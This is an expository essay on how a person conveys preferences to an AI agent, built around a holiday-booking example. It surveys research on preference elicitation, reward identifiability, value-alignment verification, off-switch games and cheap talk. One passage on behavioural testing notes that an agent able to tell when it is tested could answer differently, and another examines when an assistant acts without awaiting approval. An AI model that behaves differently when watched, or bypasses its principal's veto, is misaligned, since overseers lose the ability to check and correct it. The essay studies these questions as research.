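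| What the agent books after silence | Sea-lovers who speak | Mountain-lovers who speak | p after silence | Best booking after silence | Average payoff, all customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | A | 6.4 |
| B | none | 50% | 0.67 | B | 6.25 |

Booking the lake and booking the sea each lead customers to behave in a way that makes that booking the right response to silence. If silence leads to the lake, both kinds of customer gain 4 by speaking, so equal numbers of each speak and silence is no evidence of what a customer prefers. If silence leads to the sea, mountain-lovers gain 10 by speaking and sea-lovers gain nothing, so silence is strong enough evidence of a sea-lover to justify booking the sea.

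An agent that books the lake and keeps careful records will therefore have accurate probabilities that are of little use for judging the other policy. From those records it would value the sea at 5 for a silent customer, but once customers knew of the change, the sea would be worth 6.67 to those who stayed silent. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, and Fudenberg and Levine trace both it and self-confirming equilibrium to false beliefs about off-path behaviour. Even accurate beliefs about silent customers wouldn't settle the choice of policy. Booking the sea is the best response to silence under the second policy, but customers as a whole do slightly better under the first, because fewer mountain-lovers end up by the sea.

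The difference disappears if customers don't know the agent's policy or if objecting is no trouble for them. In the first case, they can't respond to the policy. In the second, anyone who would be unhappy with the booking says so whatever the policy is, so the agent can read silence as consent.

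## What the principal has to convey

A principal who doesn't want her assistant to guess from her silence can tell it something about what she likes. She doesn't have to describe her preferences in full. A message is enough to steer the agent to the option she intends if, once the agent has taken it in, either of these conditions holds:

1. The intended option is best under every set of preferences that the agent still thinks possible.
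2. The intended option has the highest expected utility, given the agent's new beliefs.

The principal can rely on the first condition as long as she knows which possibilities she has ruled out, but to rely on the second she has to know at least roughly what the agent believes.

The principal meets the first condition if she says "I'd rather go to the sea than to the lake or the mountains" and the agent believes her. The agent still doesn't know whether the lakeside town (A) is worth 9 to her or 1, but the sea (B) is best in both cases. Li and colleagues' test for whether to ask uses the same condition, if "acceptable" is taken to mean best.

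*RIGA* (2023) expresses the condition in terms of regret. If an option's largest regret is zero across all the preferences the agent still considers possible, it is certain to be the principal's best. In the paper's method, the agent asks her questions until some option's largest regret falls below a chosen tolerance. In the holiday case the lake's largest regret is 4, so an agent with a tolerance of 5 would book it without asking anything.

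An agent may find the right plan well before it can prove that the plan is right. In simulations for *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent found a near-optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per parameter of the reward function, but needed more questions to prove that the plan was near-optimal.

### How strong the evidence must be

Suppose the principal only drops a hint. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its odds on the sea by how many times as likely a sea-lover is as a mountain-lover to give that hint. The agent books the sea when p is above 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At p = 0.5 the odds are even, so a sea-lover must be more than 1.5 times as likely as a mountain-lover to give the hint. If 80% of sea-lovers and 40% of mountain-lovers would mention a happy childhood week at the beach, mentioning it doubles the odds. This raises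 p to 0.67, so the agent books the sea.

If she knows only that the agent's p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, she has to plan for the worst case, p = 0.3. The odds on the sea are then 3 to 7, so the evidence has to favour the sea by more than 3.5 to 1. The childhood memory would raise p only to 0.46, and the agent would book the lake.

It is harder to steer the agent to the lake. A principal might want the lake if she has never tried the sea or the mountains and accepts the agent's estimate of p = 0.7, but knows that she would take a bad holiday very hard. Her hint must favour the mountains (C) by more than about 1.56 to 1 to bring p below 0.6, where the agent stops choosing the sea. If it favours them by more than 3.5 to 1, p falls below 0.4 and the agent books the mountains. If p could have started anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, no hint favouring the mountains works for every starting value, because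 an agent that started at 0.3 would book the mountains even without the hint.

She does better to talk about how good the holidays are.

| She wants | The agent's starting p | What she has to convey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.5 | evidence that favours the sea by more than 1.5 to 1 |
| B | anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | evidence that favours the sea by more than 3.5 to 1 |
| A | 0.7 | the lake is worth more than 7, or a wrong guess is worth less than about −3.3 |
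| A | anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | the same |

At p = 0.7 the sea has an expected utility of 7, so the agent books the lake if the lake is worth more than 7. If a wrong guess is worth −3.3 instead of 0, the sea's expected utility falls to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3.3, or about 6, the same as the lake's. Either fact is enough, even if the agent learns nothing about which holiday she would like best.

If the agent can consult the principal, she also has to convey how she would respond. At p = 0.5, the agent proposes the sea, rather than booking the lake, only if it thinks a mountain-lover would veto the proposal more than a third of the time. At p = 0.4, the threshold is about 56%. A principal who wants to see proposals should therefore say that she reads them and refuses the ones she dislikes. If she wants the agent to ask her an open question at p = 0.7, she has to convey that she will answer it and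 that answering will reduce her utility by less than 3.

### Why a ranking is not enough

Suppose the agent knows that the principal ranks the sea first, the lake second and the mountains third. This ranking is enough to choose among holidays that are certain to go as planned, even if one is fully booked. But the seaside hotel may close before she arrives, and by then only the mountains would have rooms left. If the hotel has a 70% chance of staying open, booking the sea gives her a 70% chance of her favourite holiday and a 30% chance of her least favourite.

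If the sea is worth 10 and the mountains 0, that booking has an expected utility of 7. A principal who values the lake at 6 should take the chance, and one who values it at 8 should go to the lake. Both rank the three destinations in the same order, so describing that order in more detail could not help the agent choose.

The agent can settle this booking with one question at the actual odds: "Would you prefer the lake for certain, or a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of the mountains?" Decision theorists call this a standard gamble. If she also says what probability of the sea would make her indifferent, the agent learns how much she values the lake (6, if she says 0.6). Seven yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, would narrow that value to within 0.08.

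John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem in the 1940s that explains why such questions work. It makes four assumptions about a person's preferences between lotteries:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- If Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which she prefers.

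She then has a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as she does, and her choices determine everything about it except its zero point and unit. This information is cardinal, meaning that it includes how much better one option is than another, whereas an ordinal ranking gives only their order. The third assumption guarantees that the standard gamble has an indifference point.

Many people violate the fourth assumption, as the Allais choices show, and the standard gamble then measures their attitude to risk as well as how much they value the outcome. A principal who squares her probabilities and values the lake at 6 is indifferent only when the chance of the sea reaches about 0.775. An agent that assumes she maximises expected utility will record the lake as worth 7.75. It will still choose as she would between the lake and any gamble over the same two holidays. But it may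 also use the 7.75 when it is unsure what she likes, and at p = 0.7 it would then book the lake instead of the sea. It would be applying her caution about hotels closing to its own guesses about her tastes, and it is disputed whether she would want that.

### What comparisons can identify

Researchers in reward learning, who estimate a person's reward function from what she does or says, face the same problem on a larger scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what various kinds of data would leave undetermined about the reward function, even in unlimited amounts. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same data, no amount of it can distinguish them, but this matters only if they lead to different decisions.

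Write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce and g(R) for the decision it leads to. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions R and R′,

f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R).

This is the first steering condition for an agent that has learned all it can from one kind of evidence. Here is what four kinds of evidence leave open about how good each whole course of events is:

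| Evidence, in unlimited supply | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| The exact value of each course of events | nothing |
| Comparisons by someone who sometimes errs, in a known way | the zero point |
| Choices between lotteries | the zero point and the unit |
| Comparisons by someone who never errs | both of these and, in some environments, nearly everything but the order |

The agent can learn more from a person who sometimes errs than from one who never does, which is why the second and fourth rows may look reversed. Skalse and colleagues assume, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did for the off-switch game, that a person errs more often when two options are close in value, so the agent can infer how far apart they are from how often she errs. Suppose she picks the sea over the lake 88% of the time and the lake over the mountains 95% of the time. In this model, the differences in value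 are proportional to the logarithms of the odds, about 2 and 3. The lake's value is therefore about three fifths of the way from the mountains' to the sea's, or 6. If she never erred, the agent would learn only the order.

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for an agent that needs the best plan in a single, unchanging environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, for the reason the hotel example shows.

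They warn that the cardinal information in noisy comparisons depends heavily on the errors taking exactly the assumed form and on seeing each pair many times. Neither condition is likely to hold in practice. A principal may pick the sea over the lake every time because the difference is obvious, even if it matters little to her.

### When the options change

A message that tells the agent enough to make one choice may not help it make the next. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rejects the usual minimax-regret approach for this reason. It aims to learn each stakeholder's utilities so that they can be combined and reused as the available policies change. A small worst-case regret over the current policies does not show that the agent has learned those utilities. The regret bound also generally fails for a different set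 of policies, while an accurate estimate of the utilities still applies.

A change in the environment can also alter what an option leads to while the option keeps the same name. Suppose the agent has learned only that booking a certain hotel is worth 7 to the principal on average when the hotel stays open with probability 0.7. Several sets of values for the outcomes fit this average equally well.

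| Worth if the hotel is open | Worth if it closes | Average at 70% reliability | Average at 95% reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 14 | 7 | 4.5 |

The agent didn't need to tell these apart while the hotel's reliability stayed the same. When new owners raise it to 95%, an agent that has settled on the last row will book the lake, even though the hotel is now a better choice than before for a principal described by the first row. Skalse and colleagues prove that data of this kind can leave the average value of an action completely undetermined wherever its consequences differ between the old environment and the new one. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the action and the situation in which the agent takes it, and not on what follows.

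Combining different kinds of evidence helps when each kind leaves a different question open. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they examined leave similar questions open within one environment, so they suggest gathering data from several environments. For the holiday agent, this would mean finding out what the principal thought of bookings at both reliable and unreliable hotels.

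### Putting a price on preferences

Comparisons are also the main way developers learn what people want from language models. A person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always select the model the developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another slightly improves the style on two others. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but the developer would much rather have the first.

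The problem resembles the hotel example. A model is a bundle of answers to many prompts, as a lottery is a bundle of possible outcomes, and a developer comparing two models has to weigh large gains against small ones. The usual fix is to infer the size of a gain from how often people choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone would prefer one without harmful medical advice, so the two improvements would look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

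Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay for the better answer. For the holiday, this would be an alternative to the standard gamble. If the principal would pay £400 to go to the sea rather than the lake, and £600 to go to the lake rather than the mountains, the lake is again worth 6 on the scale from 0 to 10. Her answers involve no lottery, so her attitude to risk doesn't distort them. The calculation does rely on an assumption that Whitfill and Slocum also make, that each pound is worth the same to her.

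Five people gave more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the prices predicted prices it had not seen with 56% less squared error than one trained on the comparisons alone, so the prices are not just noise. The result is weaker evidence that the prices measure how much people care, because the test used more prices from the same people, who never had to pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum also report that training on the prices improved models' results on Arena-Hard, a test of how much people would like a model's answers.

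### Stating a preference or showing it

A principal can describe what she wants or let the agent study her past choices. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two in an experiment on choices between lotteries for money. The subjects clearly preferred more money to less, so the agent mainly lacked cardinal information, including each subject's attitude to risk.

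Subjects recruited online in the United States first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they did. They also decided whether the agent should receive their instructions or their choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare the agents' choices with theirs. A subject's bonus could come from any of the agents' choices or from their own, so they had good reason to instruct the agent carefully.

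Each set contained two easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better, and five hard ones, in which the lotteries had close averages or several possible prizes. The other six tested for violations of expected utility of the kind Allais described. For example, a subject might choose between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, and later between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. The second pair is the first with every chance cut to a quarter, so someone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain $3 must also take the 25% chance of $3. Many people take the certain $3 but then choose the 20% chance of $4.

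The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only a subject's instructions and the other only the subject's 13 earlier choices. The first version of the study, from April 2026, had 147 subjects. A later version has 267 and gives these rates of agreement with what subjects went on to choose:

| Questions | Agent with written instructions | Agent with past choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 99% |
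| Allais-type | 66% | 70% |
| Hard | 66% | 69% |
| All | 71% | 74% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. An agent that knew nothing about the subject was right 65% of the time, and the instructions improved on that by about two thirds as much as the choices did. A standard economic model fitted to each subject's choices reached 75%, which suggests that the agent had extracted most of the information in the choices.

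Ellis and Huang also varied how many choices the agent saw. Two hard questions or two Allais-type ones were enough to match the written instructions, but two easy ones weren't. Nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way, so the answers reveal little about any one person. A hard question divides people by their attitude to risk, much as a standard gamble near the decision threshold does.

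The subjects' instructions seem to have fallen short because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a subject's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. Subjects used "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude, which favored "expected" and "value". Longer text was not enough by itself, though, because GPT-5.4's instructions did no better than the subjects' own.

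Past choices did better for 46% of subjects, instructions did better for 28%, and 27% got the same result from both. The gap was larger for people who departed more often from expected utility. The two methods did not differ significantly for the quarter of subjects who showed no Allais-type effects. Each additional effect, up to four, lowered the accuracy of instructions by about 4.1 percentage points and that of choices by about 2.6. This may be because the preferences of subjects with more effects have more parts to describe, whereas a choice reflects all the parts at once. The gap was smaller for subjects who were more patient or more comfortable with AI.

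Subjects were poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most subjects picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistake lay in their expectations.

In the first version of the study, Claude did significantly worse with both the principal's instructions and her choices than with the choices alone. The two pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases, and in those Claude followed the choices only 34% of the time. GPT-5.4 followed them 48% of the time and did little worse with both than with the choices alone. A principal who adds a few written remarks to a good record of her choices may therefore make the agent worse at predicting her.

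The experiment gave past choices an advantage, because its new questions closely resembled the old ones. A principal who is afraid of flying can say so in one sentence, whereas an agent would need to see a great many of her bookings to work it out. Choices seem better suited to conveying how she trades one good thing against another, especially if the agent will face the same trade-offs again.

### Testing whether the agent has understood

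A principal can also check whether she has conveyed enough. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues set out to design a test, with as few questions as possible, that any robot could take but only robots with suitable values would pass. They count a robot as aligned if, by the human's standards, its plan is never worse than the best plan by more than a small amount ε.

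The robot doesn't need the human's exact reward function for this. It is enough that every plan it considers best is also best for her. Brown and colleagues assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, such as the kinds of ground a robot crosses. Let w′ be the robot's weights. For each situation, let Φ_a be the total of each feature that the human can expect after a best action a, and Φ_b the total after an inferior action b. The robot is certain to be aligned if

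w′ · (Φ_a − Φ_b) > 0

for every such pair. The inequality has to be strict. A robot that cared about nothing would score zero on both sides and regard every plan as equally good, including the human's, but it might then do anything.

In a small grid world with a goal, open ground and water, two questions are enough to check a robot's preferences against the human's. The first is whether it would rather finish at the goal than wander over more open ground, and the second is whether it would rather cross open ground than water. A robot could pass even if the numbers it assigned to the goal, ground and water were quite different from the human's. In a driving simulation, a simulated human answered questions about which of two drives was better. One test used only six questions, chosen from 100 the simulated human had answered, and classified every robot correctly. A pilot study with real people's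 answers produced a test that was 72% accurate.

Brown and colleagues also show that checking a robot's values can take much less work than learning them. If the tester knows her own reward function, can build any test environment and can see everything the robot would do in it, she needs only two environments to establish that the robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and reward function. The number of environments needed to learn an unknown reward function grows, but only logarithmically, with the number of states and the precision required.

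These results assume that the robot reliably maximises some reward function, although the two-environment result doesn't require that function to be made up of the shared features. Assuming reliable maximisation lets the tester predict the robot's behaviour everywhere else from a few answers. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in particular situations, she can never be certain, because it might act differently the next time.

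In later work, the learner does the checking. In Trinh, Chen and Brown's (2022) *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot estimates a limit that its regret is unlikely to exceed, and stops asking for demonstrations when that limit is low enough. At p = 0.96, a holiday agent working to 95% confidence could book the sea and report a limit of zero, because there is only a 4% chance that it is wrong. At p = 0.94 the limit would jump to 10, so the result depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. The robot can instead stop when it is confident that its plan improves enough on an existing one. In a user study, the robot reached the performance people wanted without needing too many demonstrations or perfect ones.

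*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents what people want as a large population of separate requirements, and drops the assumption that the agent maximises anything. Each requirement has its own measure of failure, range of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. A self-driving car might have one requirement for stop signs and another for sudden hazards, so smooth driving on empty roads cannot make up for hitting something. The agent trains on some of the requirements, and the question is how well it meets the others.

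Their measure is the average squared amount by which the agent exceeds its thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the difference between new and old requirements to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample 8 log(4/δ)/ε² new requirements, test the agent on 1/ε examples of each, and run the same number of tests on the old requirements. For an accuracy of 0.1 at 95% confidence, this means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. With a more efficient method, the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. An accuracy of 0.1 is still fairly coarse, because an agent that met nine requirements in ten and failed the rest as badly as possible would score 0.1.

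Brown and colleagues use two questions where Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use thousands of requirements, mainly because the two methods assume different things about the agent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua need no theory of how the agent decides, but they need requirements that faithfully represent what people want, and they leave open how to choose those requirements.

Behavioural tests have a further limit if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that passing a finite test then cannot single out one set of values, because agents with quite different values could all give the same answers. An agent that wants only what its principal wants has no motive to behave differently under test, but the principal cannot establish by testing alone that she has such an agent.

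## Whether the message gets through

A principal may tell the agent exactly what it needs to know and still not get the holiday she wants. The simplest reason is that the agent misunderstands her words or actions.

### Teaching or just choosing

Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.7 and watches its principal decide where to spend a free weekend. Sea-lovers enjoy the coast and the city equally for a weekend, whereas mountain-lovers always choose the city. A sea-lover who is thinking only of her weekend picks the city half the time, so seeing the principal pick it lowers p to 0.54, and the agent books the lakeside town (A). But a sea-lover who knows the agent is watching has a reason to pick the coast, because it shows what she likes. Choosing the city then proves that the principal prefers the mountains (C).

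Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she simply pursues what she wants, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to teach the agent. A literal agent assumes that she is literal, and a pedagogic agent assumes that she is teaching it. The holiday is then worth this much on average:

| | Literal agent | Pedagogic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal principal | 7.4 | 6.5 |
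| Pedagogic principal | 8.8 | 10 |

The pair does best when the principal teaches and the agent expects to be taught. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) shows how large the gain can be in a simulated kitchen. A person wants to make soup, but her robot thinks she wants salad, and she can't or won't tell it. Only the salad needs spinach, and on her second turn she waits instead of adding any. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it doesn't work out what she wants. A robot that expects to be taught reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it helps her finish the soup.

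With four recipes, a simulated person who taught and a robot that expected teaching cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. When the simulated person made many more mistakes, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. The pairs differ in the person as well as the robot, and the simulated people behave exactly as the robot's model predicts. Fisac and colleagues also point out that a pair may have several workable conventions, much as the light in the pet game could have two meanings.

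Milli and Dragan ask what happens when the agent is wrong about whether the principal is teaching. They prove that in any game with shared payoffs, a literal agent with a pedagogic principal does at least as well as a pedagogic agent with a literal principal. The proof combines two facts, both illustrated in the table: teaching a literal agent is never worse than not teaching it (8.8 against 7.4), and a literal agent is by definition the best partner for a literal principal (7.4 against 6.5).

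They conclude that taking people literally may be the safer assumption. This follows if the agent cares about the worst case, since an agent that takes its principal literally gets at least 7.4, while one that expects to be taught may get only 6.5. On average, though, expecting to be taught is better in this example when the chance that the principal is teaching exceeds 43%, because it gains 1.2 if she is and loses 0.9 if she isn't.

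The evidence from real people makes a stronger case for literal agents. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with a goal and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, giving eight possible sets of rules. One group collected points worth two cents each. The other group also earned the points that a learner would collect after watching them, and often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe. Robots then guessed the rules from the recorded moves.

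The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second, who were trying to teach. Even with these teachers, the literal robot was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pedagogic robot. This is partly because people vary. The literal model fit 89.7% of the first group better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the teachers better. In simulations, this much variation lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal robot, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

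A mixture of the two models of human teachers predicted their moves far better than either model alone, but the robot that used it guessed the rules no more accurately. This can happen when a model gets better at predicting moves whose meaning was already obvious but still misjudges the ambiguous ones.

Language models can take words too literally or read too much into them. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that many models take words literally when the meaning depends on context, though some of the best come close to human performance on selected tests. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models following instructions for a building task used context to fill gaps without being prompted to. When a speaker meant only what she literally said, they still leaned towards the contextual reading, but their actions became more erratic. The models were confident and well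 calibrated when the instructions were complete, so a principal can avoid much of this trouble by spelling out details that seem obvious.

Ellis and Huang cite a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues, which found that people differ widely in how well they can state their preferences, and that these differences affected how well AI agents then performed for them.

### When there is no room to say enough

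A principal may also be unable to pass on everything that matters. In the original off-switch game, she knows all she needs to judge the agent's proposal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side some private information. A travel assistant, for example, usually knows more about the hotels than its principal does and less about her tastes.

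In the main example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant's code is equally likely to be written for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern), and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, shut itself off or wait for her approval. The woman and the assistant receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the code doesn't run.

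| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. So even an assistant that wants only what she wants, and knows that she makes no mistakes, sometimes acts without waiting for her decision.

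If one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it would lose nothing by always waiting, and the payoff would rise to 2. If she could tell it her version instead, it would never need to wait. Extra messages can't lower the best payoff the pair can reach, because the pair can ignore them.

But Garber and colleagues also argue that a small channel can make the agent defer less than it would with no channel at all. Here is a version of their example with four systems and three types of code, where all twelve combinations are equally likely:

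| Payoff if the code runs | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| System 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| System 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| System 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

| Messages the agent can send | Its best policy | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | always wait | 5 |
| Two | run code 3 at once, otherwise wait | 6.58 |
| Three | always wait | 6.92 |

With no messages, the principal approves only on system 4, where all the code works well. Two messages let the agent distinguish code 1 from code 2, so she can also approve code 1 on system 1 and code 2 on system 2. That leaves no message for code 3. If the agent waited and sent the message for code 1, she would wrongly approve code 3 on system 1 and wrongly refuse it on system 3, so running it without asking is slightly better.

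These payoffs are rescaled from those in Garber and colleagues' proof, with one raised. With the printed payoffs, always waiting does equally well when the agent has two messages, so the example needs this small change to support their claim.

Giving the principal more information can also make the agent wait less. In another example, she at first sees only whether her system is version 1.x or 2.0, and the agent always waits. When she can see the full version number, the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent runs one of its two types of code without asking. Giving the agent less information can have the same effect.

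All of this assumes that the principal understands why the agent is asking. In the file example, an assistant that follows the best policy asks only about modern code, so she can infer from a request that the code is modern. A principal who ignores this can do worse when she has more information. Garber and colleagues give a case in which extra information lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. The information leads her to refuse an action that looks bad on average, although the agent could have asked her only when it was good.

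Garber and colleagues argue that less deference from the agent can be a problem even when it raises the payoff both sides share. The payoff function may leave out some of what the principal wants, in which case her veto is worth more than the calculation shows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also puts deference ahead of payoff. It adapts their game and claims that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee that the agent accepts shutdown, partly by penalising any first move that permanently removes later options.

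### When she has a reason to exaggerate

So far, she has had no reason to mislead the agent. If it shares her aims and they agree about the facts, telling it her true tastes gets her the best available holiday.

This changes if the agent is more willing to gamble than she is. Suppose p is 0.9 and a week in the wrong place is worth −h to her. She squares her probabilities, as a cautious person might, while the agent maximises expected utility. The lake is worth 6 to both of them.

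| h | Worth of the sea (B), by the agent's reckoning | Worth of the sea, by hers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8.5 | 7.15 |
| 20 | 7 | 4.3 |
| 38 | 5.2 | 0.88 |

When h is 20, she wants the lake and the agent would book the sea. If it believes whatever she tells it, she can get the lake by claiming h is 40. She gains by overstating the harm whenever h is between about 11 and 30.

An agent that expects this will discount her words. Suppose h is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. Every principal with h above 11 will give whatever figure gets her the lake, so the agent learns from it only that h is above 11. The average h in that range is about 25.5, so the agent values the sea at 6.4 and books it. The principal whose h really is 38 suffers most. The agent would have sent her to the lake if it had known, but she can't distinguish herself from the exaggerators.

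The principal's message can still affect what the agent does if the possible harm is larger. If h could be anywhere up to 60, principals whose h is above 11 ask for the lake. Their average h is about 35.5, so the agent books the lake for them. However precise a figure the principal gives, the agent learns only whether her h is above 11.

Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver can't check it. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can be informative when the two sides' interests are partly aligned, but that they convey only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

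Their best-known example uses the same payoffs as the delegation problem between a manager and headquarters. In the holiday version, the agent must decide what share of the budget to spend on cancellation cover. The right share by the agent's standards is θ, which only the principal knows. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The principal's ideal share is θ + b, and each side loses the square of the distance between the chosen share and its own ideal.

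Suppose b is 0.1. If the agent believed every figure she gave, she would add 0.1 to each. If it subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, so the agent can't rely on exact figures. She can still credibly tell it "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the agent then spends 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. At θ = 0.3 her ideal is 0.4, halfway between the two, so she has no reason to misreport in either direction. She can distinguish up to seven ranges when b is 0.01, but she can't convey anything when b is 0.25 or more.

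The agent can remove the conflict over the sea and the lake by applying the principal's attitude to risk instead of its own. She then gains nothing by lying about the harm or about her attitude. But she may be tempted to lie again if they disagree about the facts. For example, if she thinks the seaside hotel will probably close and can't convince the agent, she may describe a spoiled holiday as worse than it would be.

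### What a rule reveals about her

The principal could give the agent a rule instead of describing her tastes. In 1983 the economist Roger Myerson studied what he called the informed principal, who knows something the other side doesn't when she proposes the rules. The other side can learn from her proposal, including things she didn't mean to reveal.

Suppose p is 0.5 and she tells the agent not to book beach hotels. 90% of mountain-lovers would give this rule, and so would 30% of sea-lovers, because they hate crowds. The rule therefore lowers p to 0.25, and the agent books the mountains. A sea-lover who gave the rule to avoid crowds, expecting to go to the lake, gets a holiday worth 0 instead of 6.

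Myerson showed that the principal can propose a rule without revealing her private information. Different kinds of principal can achieve anything they could by proposing different rules if they all propose the same rule, under which the agent asks for the private information later and what happens after each answer is fixed in advance. She might tell the agent, "Before you book, ask me whether beach hotels are out, and if they are, whether I want the lake or the mountains." Every kind of principal could give this instruction, so the agent learns nothing about her from it, and once she answers, it doesn't have to guess.

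This matters most when the two sides' aims conflict, because the other side may use what it infers against her. When the agent shares her aims, the problem is that her message is incomplete, and she can fix it by adding that she wants to avoid the crowds.

### Threatening to withhold information

A principal whose words carry little weight may have more influence if she can commit herself in advance. Tang and Subramanian (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*, give an example with two stages. In each stage, a coin toss sets a state to 0 or 1. Only the principal sees the state, and she can tell the agent about it before the agent acts. These are the payoffs when the state is 0:

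| The agent's action | Principal, both stages | Agent, stage 1 | Agent, stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| b | 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| c or d | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 |

When the state is 1, actions c and d take the places of a and b. In the first stage, the principal very slightly prefers b and the agent very strongly prefers a. In the second stage, their preferences are identical.

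If the principal simply reveals the state each time, the agent chooses a or c in the first stage. She can do better if she can bind herself at the start to a different plan. She reveals the first state, but she will reveal the second only if the agent chose b or d. An agent that defies her gets 500 and then has to guess, which is worth about −499.5 on average, so its total is about 0.5. An agent that obeys gets 1 and then 1.01, or 2.01 in total. It therefore obeys, and she never has to carry out the threat. (Tang and Subramanian have the agent choose a or c in the second stage, but by their own payoffs b and d are worth 0.01 more.)

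The threat raises her total payoff from 2.01 to 2.02 and cuts the agent's from 501.01 to 2.01. Carrying it out would lower her payoff by about 500. If her commitment were not binding, the agent would know that she would give in and would ignore the threat.

A cautious principal could use the same method on the holiday agent. When h is 20 and p is 0.9, the agent expects booking the lake to be worth 1 less than gambling. Suppose it will know nothing about her tastes when it books next year's holiday, and a truthful answer from her then would raise the value of its choice from 6 to 10. If she commits to staying silent next year unless it books the lake now, it will give up 1 now to keep the 4 that her answer would add. She would also lose 4 if she had to carry out the threat.

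Tang and Subramanian regard such threats as an abuse of commitment. They argue that a map service shouldn't withhold directions from a driver who ignores its recommended route. They study a principal who can commit to only one stage at a time and must truthfully disclose what she finds. She then has no reason to stay silent in the final stage of the example, so the threat fails. They prove that such games always have an equilibrium in which both sides act only on their current beliefs about the state, not on what either did earlier.

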